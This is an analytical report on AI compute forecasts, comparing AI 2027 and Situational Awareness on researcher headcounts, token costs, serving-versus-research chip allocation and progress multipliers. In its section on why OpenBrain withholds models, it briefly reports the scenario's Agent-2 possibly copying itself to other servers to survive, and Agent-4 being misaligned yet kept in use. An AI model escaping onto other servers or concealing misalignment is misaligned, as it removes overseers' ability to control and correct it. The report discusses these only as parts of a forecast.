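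Dean's chips are more productive partly because his inference chip has high memory bandwidth. He also assumes that his chips are in almost constant use, while Aschenbrenner relies on a retail price, which has to cover idle chips and the seller's profit. Dean assumes that OpenAI used only 10% of its chips' capacity when serving customers in 2024, because their requests are hard to group into batches. Research agents are easier to schedule, since the company decides when they work.

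The difference in productivity matters about as much as the share does. If Dean's company gave half of its chips to agents at the end of 2027, it would have the equivalent of more than a billion researchers at 100 tokens a minute. Anyone who doubts that figure has reason to doubt the 155 million too, because both assume the same output per chip and the same rate for converting tokens into researchers.

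### How many tokens an hour of work takes

The human speeds used as yardsticks differ widely. *Counting AGIs*, an online essay on how many human-level AIs the first company to build them could run, converts typing speed to 1.2 tokens per second, Aschenbrenner's figure for internal monologue to 1.7 and reading speed to 5.3. In an earlier estimate, the researcher Tom Davidson used 10 words a second, or 13.3 tokens, as a deliberately high figure for everything a person writes, thinks and says. Epoch AI uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second.

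All of these figures describe how fast words pass through a person's head. A company replacing a researcher would need to know how many tokens its model uses to do the same work, and the model may use many of them on approaches that fail. *Counting AGIs* therefore adds a multiplier, ranging from 1 to 10,000, for the extra tokens a model needs.

Aschenbrenner anticipates part of this objection. He grants that future models will use more tokens for reasoning, but argues that he has already allowed for this by counting a person's work as 100 tokens a minute. That works only if a model can do the research a person does in a minute with 100 tokens.

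Epoch AI looked at software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a person would need between 17 and 167 hours to think through that many tokens. Below are the headcounts if agents in 2027 use as many tokens per hour of human work as GPT-5 did (own calculation).

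| Tokens per hour of human work | *Situational Awareness*, 2027 | *AI 2027*, Q1 2027 | *AI 2027*, Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 million | 2.5 million | 9.3 million |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 250,000 | 930,000 |

These numbers are still far larger than the total staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. But debugging a program is probably easier to do in few tokens than open-ended research, and there is little evidence yet on how many tokens a month-long research project would take.

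Aschenbrenner's forecast of a trillion tokens an hour is 24 trillion a day, which he compares with all the text on the internet. Companies reached that scale about two years earlier than he forecast. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was generating around 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and Google reported that its models processed 980 trillion that July. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, GPT-5 alone was already doing the thinking of 132 million people (own calculation), though nobody using it in 2025 would have described it that way.

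Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 7 million "digital workers" in 2025. It calculated GPT-5's output in two ways: from the roughly 480,000 H100e that OpenAI used to run models, and from the number of messages ChatGPT handled. It then divided that output by two measures of a working day. The measure based on human thinking speed gave 80 million workers, and the one based on the METR tasks gave between 2.4 million and 24 million. The 90% interval on the combined estimate runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. The count covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do and assumes an eight-hour working day. Aschenbrenner's researchers work around the clock, so the figure in his terms would be about 2.3 million.

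The same data suggest that Dean may have made his models too large. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, while Dean has the company running research agents on a model of 10 trillion in early 2027. Smaller models would let the same chips generate many more tokens. OpenAI's chips were producing about 460 tokens a second per H100e in 2025, more than Dean expects at the end of 2027, though from a model at least seven times smaller than his (own calculation). A company can also use small models that reason at length. It then gets more tokens from each chip, which raises the headcount, but uses more tokens on each task, which lowers it.

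Rougher estimates fall in the same range as the METR-based figures. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed used METR's data and the prices of the time to estimate that one H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks the models could already do. Dean's million H100e would then do the work of 2 million people at any moment. This relies on Amazon's price of about $12 an hour for an H100. At $3 an hour, the same spending would rent four times as many chips, so the figure would drop to 500,000 (own calculation). *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, allows each AI worker 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 100 a second during working hours, and estimates that the world's computing power could support about 6.8 million workers. By that standard, Dean's agents at the end of 2027 amount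 to 2.6 million people.

Output tokens account for only part of the compute an agent uses, because agents also read. In METR's tests on AI research tasks, which caseymilkweed quotes, an agent running for eight hours wrote about 499,000 tokens but read about 29 million. Neither forecast's headcount includes the compute for reading, although chips can process input much faster than they generate output, and a company can save and reuse much of the input processing.

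### What an hour of research costs

Another way to test the forecasts is to look at the hourly cost of research they imply. *Situational Awareness* puts the cost of a human-researcher-equivalent at $0.18 an hour, based on a price of $0.03 per thousand tokens. Dean expects the leading company to spend $45 billion on compute in the last quarter of 2027. If 6% of that spending runs his agents, work equivalent to one person's, at 10 tokens a second, costs about $0.05 an hour, and each agent copy, which runs much faster, costs about $2 an hour (own calculation).

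Agents in real use cost much more in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so the average must have been above $940. Since the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, an hour of agent time cost at least $38 (own calculation). OpenAI's own cost is lower than its prices, but probably not by enough to bring $38 down to $2.

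The number of agents was also modest. For illustration, 3.1 agent-days per human day in an organisation of 3,000 researchers would be about 3,100 agents running around the clock. Dean forecasts 300,000 copies in the first quarter of 2027. OpenAI's agents also could not each replace a researcher, because in the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

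The first AI to match top human experts could cost much more still to run. The forum post *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* argues that, because models can do harder tasks if they reason for longer, a company might first reach expert level with a model that needs huge amounts of inference, well before it can do the same work cheaply. In the post's example, a company has $15 million of compute an hour, and the AI costs ten times as much as a human expert paid $300 an hour. The company could run 5,000 copies at once, which the post counts as equivalent to 20,000 experts because AI does not stop at the end of the working day.

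| Source | Cost of one hour | What the hour measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, Q4 2027 | $0.05 | One person's thinking at 10 tokens a second |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2027 | $0.18 | One person's thinking at 100 tokens a minute |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | $1 to $10 | Software work that takes a person an hour |
| caseymilkweed | About $6 | Software work that takes a person an hour |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | At least $38 | One agent's running time |
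| *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* | $3,000 | A top expert's work, when AI first matches it |

The post's budget is close to that of the company in Dean's scenario, which spends about $20 million an hour on compute at the end of 2027. The gap between 20,000 experts and 26 million people therefore comes almost entirely from the cost of each one. Running the 20,000 experts would take all of the company's chips. With 6% of its chips, the company could run about 1,200 experts (own calculation), fewer than the number of people the leading AI companies employ. According to the post, such a company might do better to run cheaper, less capable agents and complete more tasks.

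How much this matters depends on how quickly the cost falls. The post notes that GPT-4o mini was roughly as capable as GPT-4, about 100 times cheaper, and trained about a year and a half later, which is a 20-fold improvement a year. Its author concedes that the example is striking, but expects AI research to be faster by then. If the number of experts grew 50-fold in a year, the company would go from 20,000 to a million. In the discussion below the post, the author guesses that experts might be scarce for three months or less. At 50-fold a year, a company that kept its agents at 6% would still need about two and a half years to get from 1,200 experts to the workforce Dean projects for the end of 2027 (own calculation).

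## When compute moves to research and what customers still get

The division of compute in *AI 2027* changes abruptly in the first quarter of 2027. Dean forecasts that the share used to serve customers falls from 28% to 20%, after losing only two percentage points over the previous year, while the share used for experiments rises from 6% to 14%.

The change is a little less abrupt than it looks, because the 2026 figures are averages for a whole year and the next column covers three months, which puts the midpoints of the two periods seven and a half months apart. Between those midpoints, the share of compute used for serving customers still falls by about one percentage point a month, roughly six times as fast as in the year before (own calculation). It then falls by only one point a quarter until the racing ending, when it falls by five points.

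In the scenario, OpenBrain starts moving compute from customers to research when AI makes its researchers much faster, some weeks before AI can do all of their coding. Serving customers averages 20% of its compute over the first quarter of 2027, so the shift has to begin in January or earlier. At that point OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress but still works in teams under human researchers. The superhuman coder does not arrive until March.

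### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

The first half of the story runs to September 2027, and Manuel reposted it with its footnotes on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI Futures Project continues the story in the racing ending. The two parts give these dates for each model.

| Model | In use inside OpenBrain | Available to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026, with a cheaper version in late 2026 |
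| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Still unreleased in May 2027, with no plans for a release |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Only as the smaller Agent-3-mini, in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | No public release |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Senior officials in December 2027, the public by mid-2028 |

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after several competitors match its previous public model. Late in 2026 it adds Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much to use. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, and only a small group inside the company and the government knows what it can do. In April it decides to keep Agent-3 in-house "for the foreseeable future". Customers get no major new model from OpenBrain for about half a year, although the number of chips serving them keeps growing.

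In July, other American companies release models approaching the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. According to a footnote in the text Manuel reposted, OpenBrain designed it to run efficiently so that serving it would not delay internal work. With the same chips, the company can answer about ten times as many requests as with Agent-3, and in the third quarter of 2027 it also uses more chips to serve customers than before.

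The final race begins in October, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. By November, OpenBrain is running Agent-5 internally. In December, according to AI Futures Project, the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, at a high price. A wider group in government, business, the media and the military can choose from software products and small AIs that Agent-5 has designed. The public gets Agent-5 itself by mid-2028, more than half a year after OpenBrain started using it.

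Serving loses chips only in that last quarter, so for most of 2027 customers lose only access to the best models. A customer who wanted more of the existing service would hardly notice the shift, but a company that wanted to use Agent-2 for its own AI research could not buy it.

### Why OpenBrain keeps its best models

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous. Its safety team has found that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there. The scenario puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision and adds that the company actually wants to focus on its own research. Another footnote in Manuel's copy adds that post-training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so the company sees no particular need to turn it into a product yet.

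The shift to research reflects a judgement that a chip running Agent-2 for OpenBrain's researchers is worth more than the same chip running it for a customer. In the story, competitors are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Faster research extends that lead, while selling Agent-2 would let competitors use it to speed up their own work. OpenBrain's two major releases, Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini, both come just after competitors catch up with its public models. To keep its customers, OpenBrain only has to sell something better than the best alternative.

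OpenBrain's strategy of withholding Agent-2 until July depends on the size of its lead. If competitors were six weeks behind instead of six months, OpenBrain would be selling an inferior product for most of the time it held the model back. It would have to release the model or lose customers, and it would have less reason to expect its research to produce results before sales suffered.

The split of compute between research and customers also depends on which company leads. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post discussing a critique of the scenario, includes the critic's remark that Google would be much more likely than OpenBrain to use a vastly improved model internally and much less likely to sell it directly to the public. Google can pay for chips with its advertising income, while a company that depends on AI sales and investors' money has less freedom to reserve a model for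 internal use.

Security is a separate reason for OpenBrain to serve customers with a lesser model. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2 in under two hours by copying a file of about 2.5 TB in 25 pieces from 25 servers. OpenBrain then shuts down most of its data centres' outside connections, but keeps the fast links between the centres that train the model because cutting them would slow its research too much. Agent-3 is about four times as large as Agent-2, and by May OpenBrain has closed enough high-bandwidth connections that a similar theft would take more than three months.

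Ten terabytes over three months is about 1.3 megabytes a second. If that were the limit on all data leaving a data centre, the centre could send customers about 28 billion tokens a day, at four bytes per token (own calculation). By Dean's estimates, OpenAI was already sending its users around a trillion tokens a day in 2024. The scenario does not give such a limit, and the three months may refer only to what a thief could take unnoticed. But tight security of this kind would hurt serving more than research, because answers to customers have to leave the data centre, while an agent's code and results can stay inside.

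### Sales pay for the chips

A company that pays for its chips with customer revenue cannot deprive those customers of computing power for long. Dean projects 2027 revenue of $140 billion and compute costs of $100 billion, although his quarterly spending figures add up to $120 billion. The last two columns of this table compare the revenue he projects with the compute he forecasts for serving customers (own calculation).

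| Year | Revenue | Compute cost | Average serving compute (H100e) | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion | 82,500 | $48,000 |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | 300,000 | $47,000 |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | 1.12 million | $40,000 |
| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | 1.8 million | $78,000 |

OpenBrain's revenue first exceeds the cost of its compute in 2026, just before the company begins to favour research. In 2027, each chip that serves customers has to bring in almost twice as much revenue as in 2026. Agent-3-mini might achieve that, since it does the work of a skilled employee and needs relatively few chips. But it goes on sale only in July, and until then OpenBrain is selling models from 2026. Dean's revenue forecast is therefore hard to reconcile with the delayed releases unless sales in the second half of the year are enormous. He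 cites the forecasting group FutureSearch, which projected that revenue could reach $100 billion by mid-2027. FutureSearch found that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest any company has done it, though it would fit a trend towards shorter times.

Suppose that the company cuts serving by a quarter throughout 2027, and revenue falls in proportion (own calculation):

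1. Serving would have averaged 1.8 million H100e, so the cut frees 450,000, about 4% of the company's compute.
2. Revenue falls by $35 billion, from $140 billion to $105 billion.
3. If compute costs $100 billion, the company has only $5 billion left for everything else. If it costs $120 billion, revenue falls $15 billion short.
4. The 450,000 H100e cost the company between $4 billion and $5 billion that year, so it gives up seven or eight dollars of revenue for every dollar's worth of compute it moves.

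In return, the company could increase its experiment compute by about 16%, or the compute for its research agents by 70%. It could get more compute by keeping its customers and buying more chips. Dean puts the total cost of owning an H100e at $15,000 in 2027, so $35 billion would pay for 2.3 million of them, five times as many as the cut frees.

An AI company can redirect chips it has within days, while new ones may take months to arrive. Dean expects limited capacity for packaging chips and making high-bandwidth memory to hold back supply. In June 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, so it would lose a lot of progress by waiting six months for a delivery. Whether a company should serve customers less therefore depends on how fast its research is going. At twice the normal pace, it would probably lose more by cutting sales than by waiting for the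 chips.

The example also assumes the worst case for revenue, since a company would first cut the uses that earn least, such as free accounts, and could raise prices for everyone else. If the first 25% of serving compute it cut had earned only 5% of revenue, it would lose $7 billion. The cut in Dean's table is smaller, at a tenth of serving compute in the fourth quarter. That would reduce revenue by about $3.4 billion if revenue were spread evenly over the year and fell in proportion to serving compute, compared with $45 billion of compute spending in that quarter (own calculation).

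The government could also give OpenBrain other companies' chips. In August 2027, the White House draws up a plan to take over other American companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. AI Futures Project estimates that this would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. Based on Dean's figure of 80 million H100e worldwide in late 2027, OpenBrain would gain 24 million, eleven times what it uses for serving in the third quarter (own calculation). Other companies' customers would then lose the most.

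### The slower schedule in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner gives two schedules. In the faster one, AGI in 2027 leads to superintelligence in 2028. In the slower one, the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate, and progress speeds up in stages. The table compares these stages with *AI 2027*.

| Speedup from AI | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness*, slower schedule |
|---|---|---|
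| 1.5 times | Early 2026 | 2026/27 (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 times | January 2027 | 2027/28 (more than 3 times) |
| 10 times | June 2027 | 2028/29 (10 times or more) |

In his first stage, AI can do much of an engineer's work but has blind spots elsewhere. In the second, it automates more than 90% of research, but the company still has to learn how to coordinate huge numbers of AI researchers. The tenfold speedup comes only with full automation. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches that pace while its best human researchers still contribute, and removing them would slow research by half.

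The time between the stages matters as much to customers as the dates, because a slower transition would let the company give new chips to research instead of taking old ones from customers. OpenBrain goes from a threefold to a tenfold speedup in five months. At Dean's projected growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, a company's total compute would grow by about two-thirds in that time, so serving's share could fall from 20% to 12% without moving any chips away from serving. Aschenbrenner allows about a year for the same step, long enough for the share to fall to 6% in the same way (own calculation).

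*Situational Awareness* suggests that automated researchers might soon find ways to train models on all of their company's inference chips, which Aschenbrenner thinks would give them at least ten times as much compute. Taken literally, this would leave customers with no compute during training. Aschenbrenner mentions the idea in a list of possible efficiencies and does not weigh it against lost sales. He also gives no schedule for moving compute and does not discuss what customers would keep.

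### How the trigger date has moved

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By the time they published, the authors' median forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030.

The 2027 date for the superhuman coder depends heavily on the assumption that AI's time horizon will double faster and faster. METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. AI Futures Project assumed that the horizon would grow from 30 minutes to a little over a year of working time, which requires about 12 doublings. The first would take four months, and each later one would be 15% easier. If this means 15% less time, the 12 doublings take 23 months and, starting in April 2025, end in March 2027. If every doubling took four months, they would take four years, and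 the superhuman coder would arrive in spring 2029 (own calculation).

AI Futures Project switched to a slightly less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, when it released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. In April 2026, it moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Its reasons included new METR data and faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland had lowered his to four and a half. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced, from three years to one, the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need.

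AI Futures Project's next update came after *AI 2040*, its July 2026 scenario, and moved its dates only slightly earlier. The group now combines three estimates of when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. The three give similar dates. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster, put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, lower than the model's 70%.

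For the programmer method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would take about 21 months to rise from 1 to 19, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Anthropic's employee surveys imply a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would move the date to autumn 2027 (own calculation). A reader objected below the update that no speedup, however large, shows that AI can work without human programmers. This is a serious gap in the method, because a team can be 20 times faster and still depend on people for one essential step.

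The revenue method has a different weakness, which the group partly acknowledges, because revenue depends on both how capable a company's models are and how much compute it gives to inference. If a company moved chips from customers to research, its revenue would grow more slowly while its internal AI improved faster. A forecaster who relied on revenue would then predict too late a date for the Automated Coder.

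The group also estimates that if events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder will arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Its formula counts from April 2025 to the start of 2027, but the scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Counting to March gives about November 2027 at 75% and mid-2028 at 60% (own calculation). All the dates in the update assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so government restrictions or voluntary pauses would make the dates later.

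### More compute to move, but slower growth

The later the trigger comes, the more chips the company has. Dean's table does not cover 2028, but he expects limits on silicon wafer production to slow the growth in chip production after 2027. On his figures, the world's stock of chips would then grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold. This report's table shows what a trigger in mid-2028 would mean if the company's compute grew from 15 million H100e in late 2027 at 1.7-fold a year, or if it kept growing at 3.4-fold (own calculation).

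| | First quarter of 2027 | Mid-2028, slower growth | Mid-2028, 3.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (H100e) | 7 million | 21 million | 32 million |
| Compute in eight percentage points | 560,000 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million |
| Serving at 20% | 1.4 million | 4.2 million | 6.4 million |

The same fall in the share of compute used to serve customers, from 28% to 20%, would therefore give research three to five times as much compute as in *AI 2027*. Customers would also have far more chips afterwards than in the scenario, assuming demand had kept their share at 28% until then.

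However, customers would be more likely to lose some of the chips they already had. If their share of the company's compute falls from 28% to 20%, total compute has to grow by 40% for them to keep the same number of chips. This takes a little over three months at 3.4-fold growth a year, but almost eight months at 1.7-fold growth. If the company made the change in three months, customers would lose about 3% of their chips at the faster rate and 19% at the slower one (own calculation). The company would also have more revenue at risk than in early 2027, because many more businesses would depend on its models by mid-2028.

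## How the two forecasts get from agents to a research speedup

A company that moves chips from customers to research gives up revenue in exchange for faster progress. The size of this speedup is the part of both forecasts with the least data behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimate a progress multiplier for each of four milestones, then work out how quickly OpenBrain gets from one to the next. Aschenbrenner argues more directly for a single tenfold speedup. Neither result would change much if the company divided its compute differently.

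### Years of human research, divided by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the superhuman coder, which they assume arrives in March 2027. The second milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher. Measured in doublings of the value of their work, its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. The fourth, artificial superintelligence, has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

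They estimate how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, with a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips. They then divide that time by the progress multiplier, which rises smoothly from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next one | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 0.3 years |
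| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

All the times are medians. Because the multiplier rises exponentially along the way, this formula reproduces the last column (own calculation):

time with AI help = human-only time × (1/first multiplier − 1/second multiplier) ÷ ln(second multiplier/first multiplier)

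For the second gap, that is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10, or 0.30 years. Crossing all three gaps would take humans well over a century of research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for crossing them is about a year. Their 80% interval for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected slower progress, with medians of 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second.

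The human-only times are based mostly on judgement. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. If it isn't, people might need about two years to build new training environments, or about five if those environments take much more compute or the problem calls for new science.

The 19-year figure assumes that equal gains in ability require total research effort to grow by the same proportion. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that building an AI equal to the company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that building a superhuman researcher takes another 5. Total effort has then grown by half, from 10 to 15 years. The next gap is by definition twice as large, so effort has to grow by half twice more, to 33.75 years, which means about 19 further years. If the second step took 10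 years instead of 5, the next would take 60.

This depends on an assumption about diminishing returns. In the 19-year case, each doubling of total research effort doubles the AI's research ability about four times. Any value above one means that progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating. Tom Davidson's best guess for this value was two in 2022, and he has since lowered it to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss Epoch AI's economic model GATE and the view of Erdil and Barnett, who think the value is probably near or below one once you count the need for experiments and data. In that case, software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the explosion died out. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that these lower estimates measure how much less computing power new methods need to reproduce old abilities, and leave out the value of abilities that the old methods could never have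 reached. They concede that such gains are harder to measure, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

The smooth rise of the multiplier is also an assumption. AI Futures Project used the same kind of curve in its companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. One critic extended that curve backwards and got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research down at the time. Lifland accepted some of the critic's other points. His mid-2025 revision of the model added terms for research labour and accumulated research but kept the curve. The curve's shape matters less after the superhuman coder arrives. If the multiplier stayed at 5 until the superhuman researcher arrived, the first gap would take about four months longer (own calculation).

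### How a superhuman coder makes research five times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100-fold. Researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. To estimate the overall effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland list four gains and one loss.

| Effect | Change in the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
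| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first gain comes from concentrating chips on a company's most important team, which becomes worthwhile once code takes almost no time to write. That team might get a fifth of the company's experiment compute. Giving it all of the compute would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would stand idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If writing code took almost no time, the team could go nearly five times as fast.

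Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges gives 5.85 (own calculation). Kokotajlo and Lifland combine the ranges to get 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, but settle on 5, which they call "just a guess". All four gains are ways of getting more research out of the same chips, and the programmers' saved hours count only because they make that possible.

A good reason to distrust the method is that it gives a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reject because it "feels too high". They list this result among the limitations of the multiplier of 5 and say it points to a lower value.

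### The 25, and what follows from it

The estimate for the superhuman AI researcher relies on two other methods, both based on surveys. The first starts with a hypothetical company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast as before. Its chips are no faster, so researchers have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking as before.

In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% because research at leading companies depends more on compute. They extrapolate to a thirtieth of the compute and get 22%. Agents that run 30 times as fast at 22% efficiency give a multiplier of about 7. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply this by 3 because there are also 30 times as many agents, by 2.5 because every agent is as good as the best researcher,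 and by 0.25 to 0.95 because the agents all approach problems in similar ways. The resulting estimate is a 26-fold research speedup, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The 22% looks like a mistake, since the formula in the footnote gives 26%. Correcting it would raise the final multiplier only to about 28. The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters far more. The same steps give a multiplier of about 50 with the poll's median answer and about 10 with its lowest answer, 20% (own calculation).

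The second method uses a March 2024 survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how much faster AI would progress if each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because roughly half of AI progress comes from more training compute, and the copies would speed up only the other half. They then multiply by 2.5 for quality and get about 24.

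The agreement between 26 and 24 is also less impressive than it seems, because both methods use the same figure of 2.5. That figure comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The respondents estimated that a company's research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone matched its best researcher as it would if everyone matched its median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland take the square root, 2.5, because real companies already have researchers of mixed ability.

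The 250 comes from the same survey. Respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above a superhuman one, which multiplies the earlier 25 by 3.25 squared, or about 10. If the factor for taste were 2 instead, the 250 would be 100 (own calculation). Another 1.25 of these tenfold jumps would multiply the pace by a further 18, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce that to 8 for diminishing returns and reach 2,000.

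Eight people's answers to a hypothetical question affect three of the four multipliers. The high multipliers also determine whether the scenario ends in 2027 or much later. If the multiplier rose to 25 and stayed there, going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take nearly five years (own calculation).

Dean's compute supplement gives multipliers of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for the four quarters of 2027 in the story, while the 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 are for milestones. Even allowing for this, the two series differ slightly. The story gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 4 rather than 5, and Dean's supplement lists 50 for the third quarter, although the superhuman researcher, at 25, arrives only in August. The difference may be because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their estimates after the team had fixed the story's events.

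### Where the chips come in

To have a superhuman coder, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same standard for all research tasks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5% because it is roughly the share research agents get in Dean's table when the superhuman coder arrives (4% in 2026 and 6% in the first quarter of 2027). In their example, a company with 10 million H100e could use 5% of them to run 200,000 copies of a superhuman researcher at about 400 tokens a second. They count these as 50,000 agents, since one agent may use several copies at once. That is about 30 times the number of researchers they expect OpenBrain to have, which implies around 1,700 human researchers (own calculation).

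The 5% therefore limits how much compute the AI can use and still qualify as a superhuman coder. A company that gave its agents 10% would have twice as many of them, but Kokotajlo and Lifland would still assign its superhuman coder a multiplier of 5. If they had set the limit at 2.5%, the AI would have to do the same work with half the compute, and the milestone would come later. As they describe it, their simulation takes the human-only times and the multipliers as inputs, so changing Dean's share for agents from 6% to 20%, or his share for experiments from 35% to 10%, would not change any multiplier.

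They deliberately base every multiplier on a company with the staff and compute they project for OpenBrain, so that the multiplier reflects the AI and not the company that runs it. If compute could vary, they explain, a company that acquired more chips would get a higher multiplier without any change in its AI, because AI workers can make better use of abundant compute than people can.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that compute for training and experiments stays at the level it had when the company trained its superhuman coder, and they list this among the things they had no time to improve. In Dean's table, experiment compute grows more than fivefold between the first and last quarters of 2027. The takeoff forecast thus leaves out the effect of the largest reallocation of chips in the scenario. By the rule they derived from the Slack poll, five times as much experiment compute would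 almost double the pace of research (own calculation), so their forecast is cautious on this point. Economists have tried to measure directly how far agents can replace experiments, and AI Futures Project replaced the forecast's method with a new model in December 2025.

### The tenfold speedup in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* has four steps:

1. A leading lab has a few hundred researchers. Automated researchers would do the work of 100 million people, so research effort grows by a factor that he rounds to a million.
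2. The automated researchers have no more chips for experiments than human researchers would.
3. They would nevertheless get at least ten times as much out of each chip.
4. Algorithmic progress therefore runs at least ten times as fast. At the current trend, which he puts at half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress takes one year and makes training 100,000 times as efficient.

The first step matters less than it seems to, because the factor of 10 comes from the third. Aschenbrenner asked colleagues at AI labs how much compute they could save by avoiding bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the informative ones, and they said three to ten times on most projects. His estimate of "at least" 10 therefore starts at the top of their range, so he needs other savings as well.

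He expects the savings to come from experiments that use less compute and from better intuition. He expects training clusters to be large enough by then to repeat GPT-4's training run 100,000 times a year, which would let the agents test new architectures on models of that size. He describes an intern at a leading lab who kept proposing experiments, and a senior researcher who told the intern what the results would be. An AI that had learned from every experiment the lab ever ran might predict even more results. He also quotes the researcher Jason Wei, who thinks that people who can set up a complicated run correctly on instinct are 10 to 100 times as productive as others. These are reasons to think that large compute savings exist, but only the estimate of three to ten times quantifies them.

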